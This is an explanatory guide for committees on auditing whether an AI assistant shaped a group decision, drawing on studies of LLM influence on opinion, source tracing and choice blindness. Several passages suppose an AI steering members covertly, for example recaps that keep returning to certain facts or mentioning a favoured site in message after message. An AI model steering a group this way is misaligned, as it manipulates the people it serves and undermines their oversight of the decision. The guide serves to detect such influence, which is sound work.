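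Counting how many members changed their votes helps show whether the AI shaped a decision only when the count is read together with the reasons members recorded and the order in which facts came up. If the clinic committee's members pool their facts and all switch from site B to site A, every vote has changed, for good reasons. If the AI's recaps keep returning to the buses and the rent, the members may all vote for B again, and the count of changed votes will be zero despite the AI's influence.

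The group also has to decide which kinds of influence it accepts. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggest comparing an AI's effect with that of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced material, question experts, discuss the issue and then answer the survey again. In their experiment, 4,088 people in the US chatted one-to-one with one of six LLMs, mostly about policy. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls.

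This is some reassurance that the models were not pushing people in arbitrary directions. But the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans and the chats did not, so a similar direction does not mean a similar process. A committee has no poll to compare itself with, but it can ask whether members would have accepted the same influence from a colleague who used it openly. They would probably welcome a colleague who reminded them of the lease, but not one who mentioned a favourite site in five messages in a row.

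**Origin.** This check requires a complete record, including the AI's instructions, its private messages and every draft. Zaghouani proposes a log that stores each contribution in its original wording, with the time, the round, an anonymous contributor label and links to any evidence. Different people could be allowed to see different parts of the log.

Tracing can expose errors that nobody noticed during the discussion. In one charity discussion, GPT-5 mini repeatedly averaged the members' proposals and asked them to accept the result. One member wanted 20% for the rainforest, 40% for children and 40% for Sudan, but later typed the numbers in a different order. The member then added "20 for rainforest", but the AI still counted 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan. It proposed 21% for the rainforest and 45% for Sudan, when the correct averages were 14% and 52%. Time ran out before anyone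 corrected the mistake.

Even with a complete transcript, working out who shaped a decision takes judgement. Luthra and colleagues used AI to trace the chains of sources behind decisions and corrections. A person who checked samples of these chains agreed with every step in 62–86% of them, depending on the sample. In a short meeting, two members can trace the three or four items that mattered most and compare their answers. They should also ask who chose the options, because someone can make the final choice from a list that an AI wrote. In the study, more than half of the scientist's own decisions drew on another participant's contributions, mostly ideas from the lead AI agent.

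Software is not yet good at recognizing whose points a group has ignored. Choi and Nixon generated conversations in which two speakers dismissed everything a third suggested, then measured how much later messages echoed each person's ideas. The ignored speaker scored about the same as the others, because people repeat an idea when they reject it and say "yeah" without adopting it. A person therefore has to read the discussion. Coverage and erasure scores can help find points missing from a summary, and the Discourse Quality Index rates how well people argued, but none of these measures shows whether the ramp affected the choice of site.

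A group that accepts everything the AI suggests may have a very good AI or may have stopped checking. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, a list of 20 will contain at least one mistake about 88% of the time, so a group that rejected none of the 20 should look again, for example by checking five randomly chosen suggestions against the original documents. A high rejection rate doesn't guarantee independence, because members may reject many small suggestions and still accept the one that decides the matter.

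People can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes handed them the other face as if they had chosen it. Many did not notice and explained why they preferred it.

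Strandberg and colleagues used the same trick on political opinions, secretly reversing some of people's survey answers. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and those who argued aloud for a false answer changed their attitudes most. Asking members to defend a decision can therefore strengthen their attachment to an idea that came from the AI. Each member should first reread the note they wrote before the meeting, then explain what changed. Asking for the best objection to the decision is a harder test than asking for supporting reasons, because a polished AI summary usually supplies those.

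Running an extra **parallel group** is worth the effort when a decision is expensive and hard to reverse. In the city experiment, 31% of groups without AI chose the best city. If that is the usual rate, exactly one of two such groups would choose it 43% of the time. A different answer from a parallel group is therefore a reason to read both transcripts, but it doesn't prove steering.

A group without AI is usually a better comparison than a group using another model. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models they tested affected opinion. Two models from different companies could therefore steer two groups the same way, and the matching decisions would look like confirmation.

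The full audit would take longer than many meetings. For a routine decision, comparing the votes and tracing the most important item takes about ten minutes, and a committee can save the other checks for decisions that are costly or seriously affect people who are not at the meeting. Someone who neither configured the AI nor chaired the meeting should lead the audit. If the committee plans to sign a lease, it should finish the audit first, while a rerun can still change the decision.
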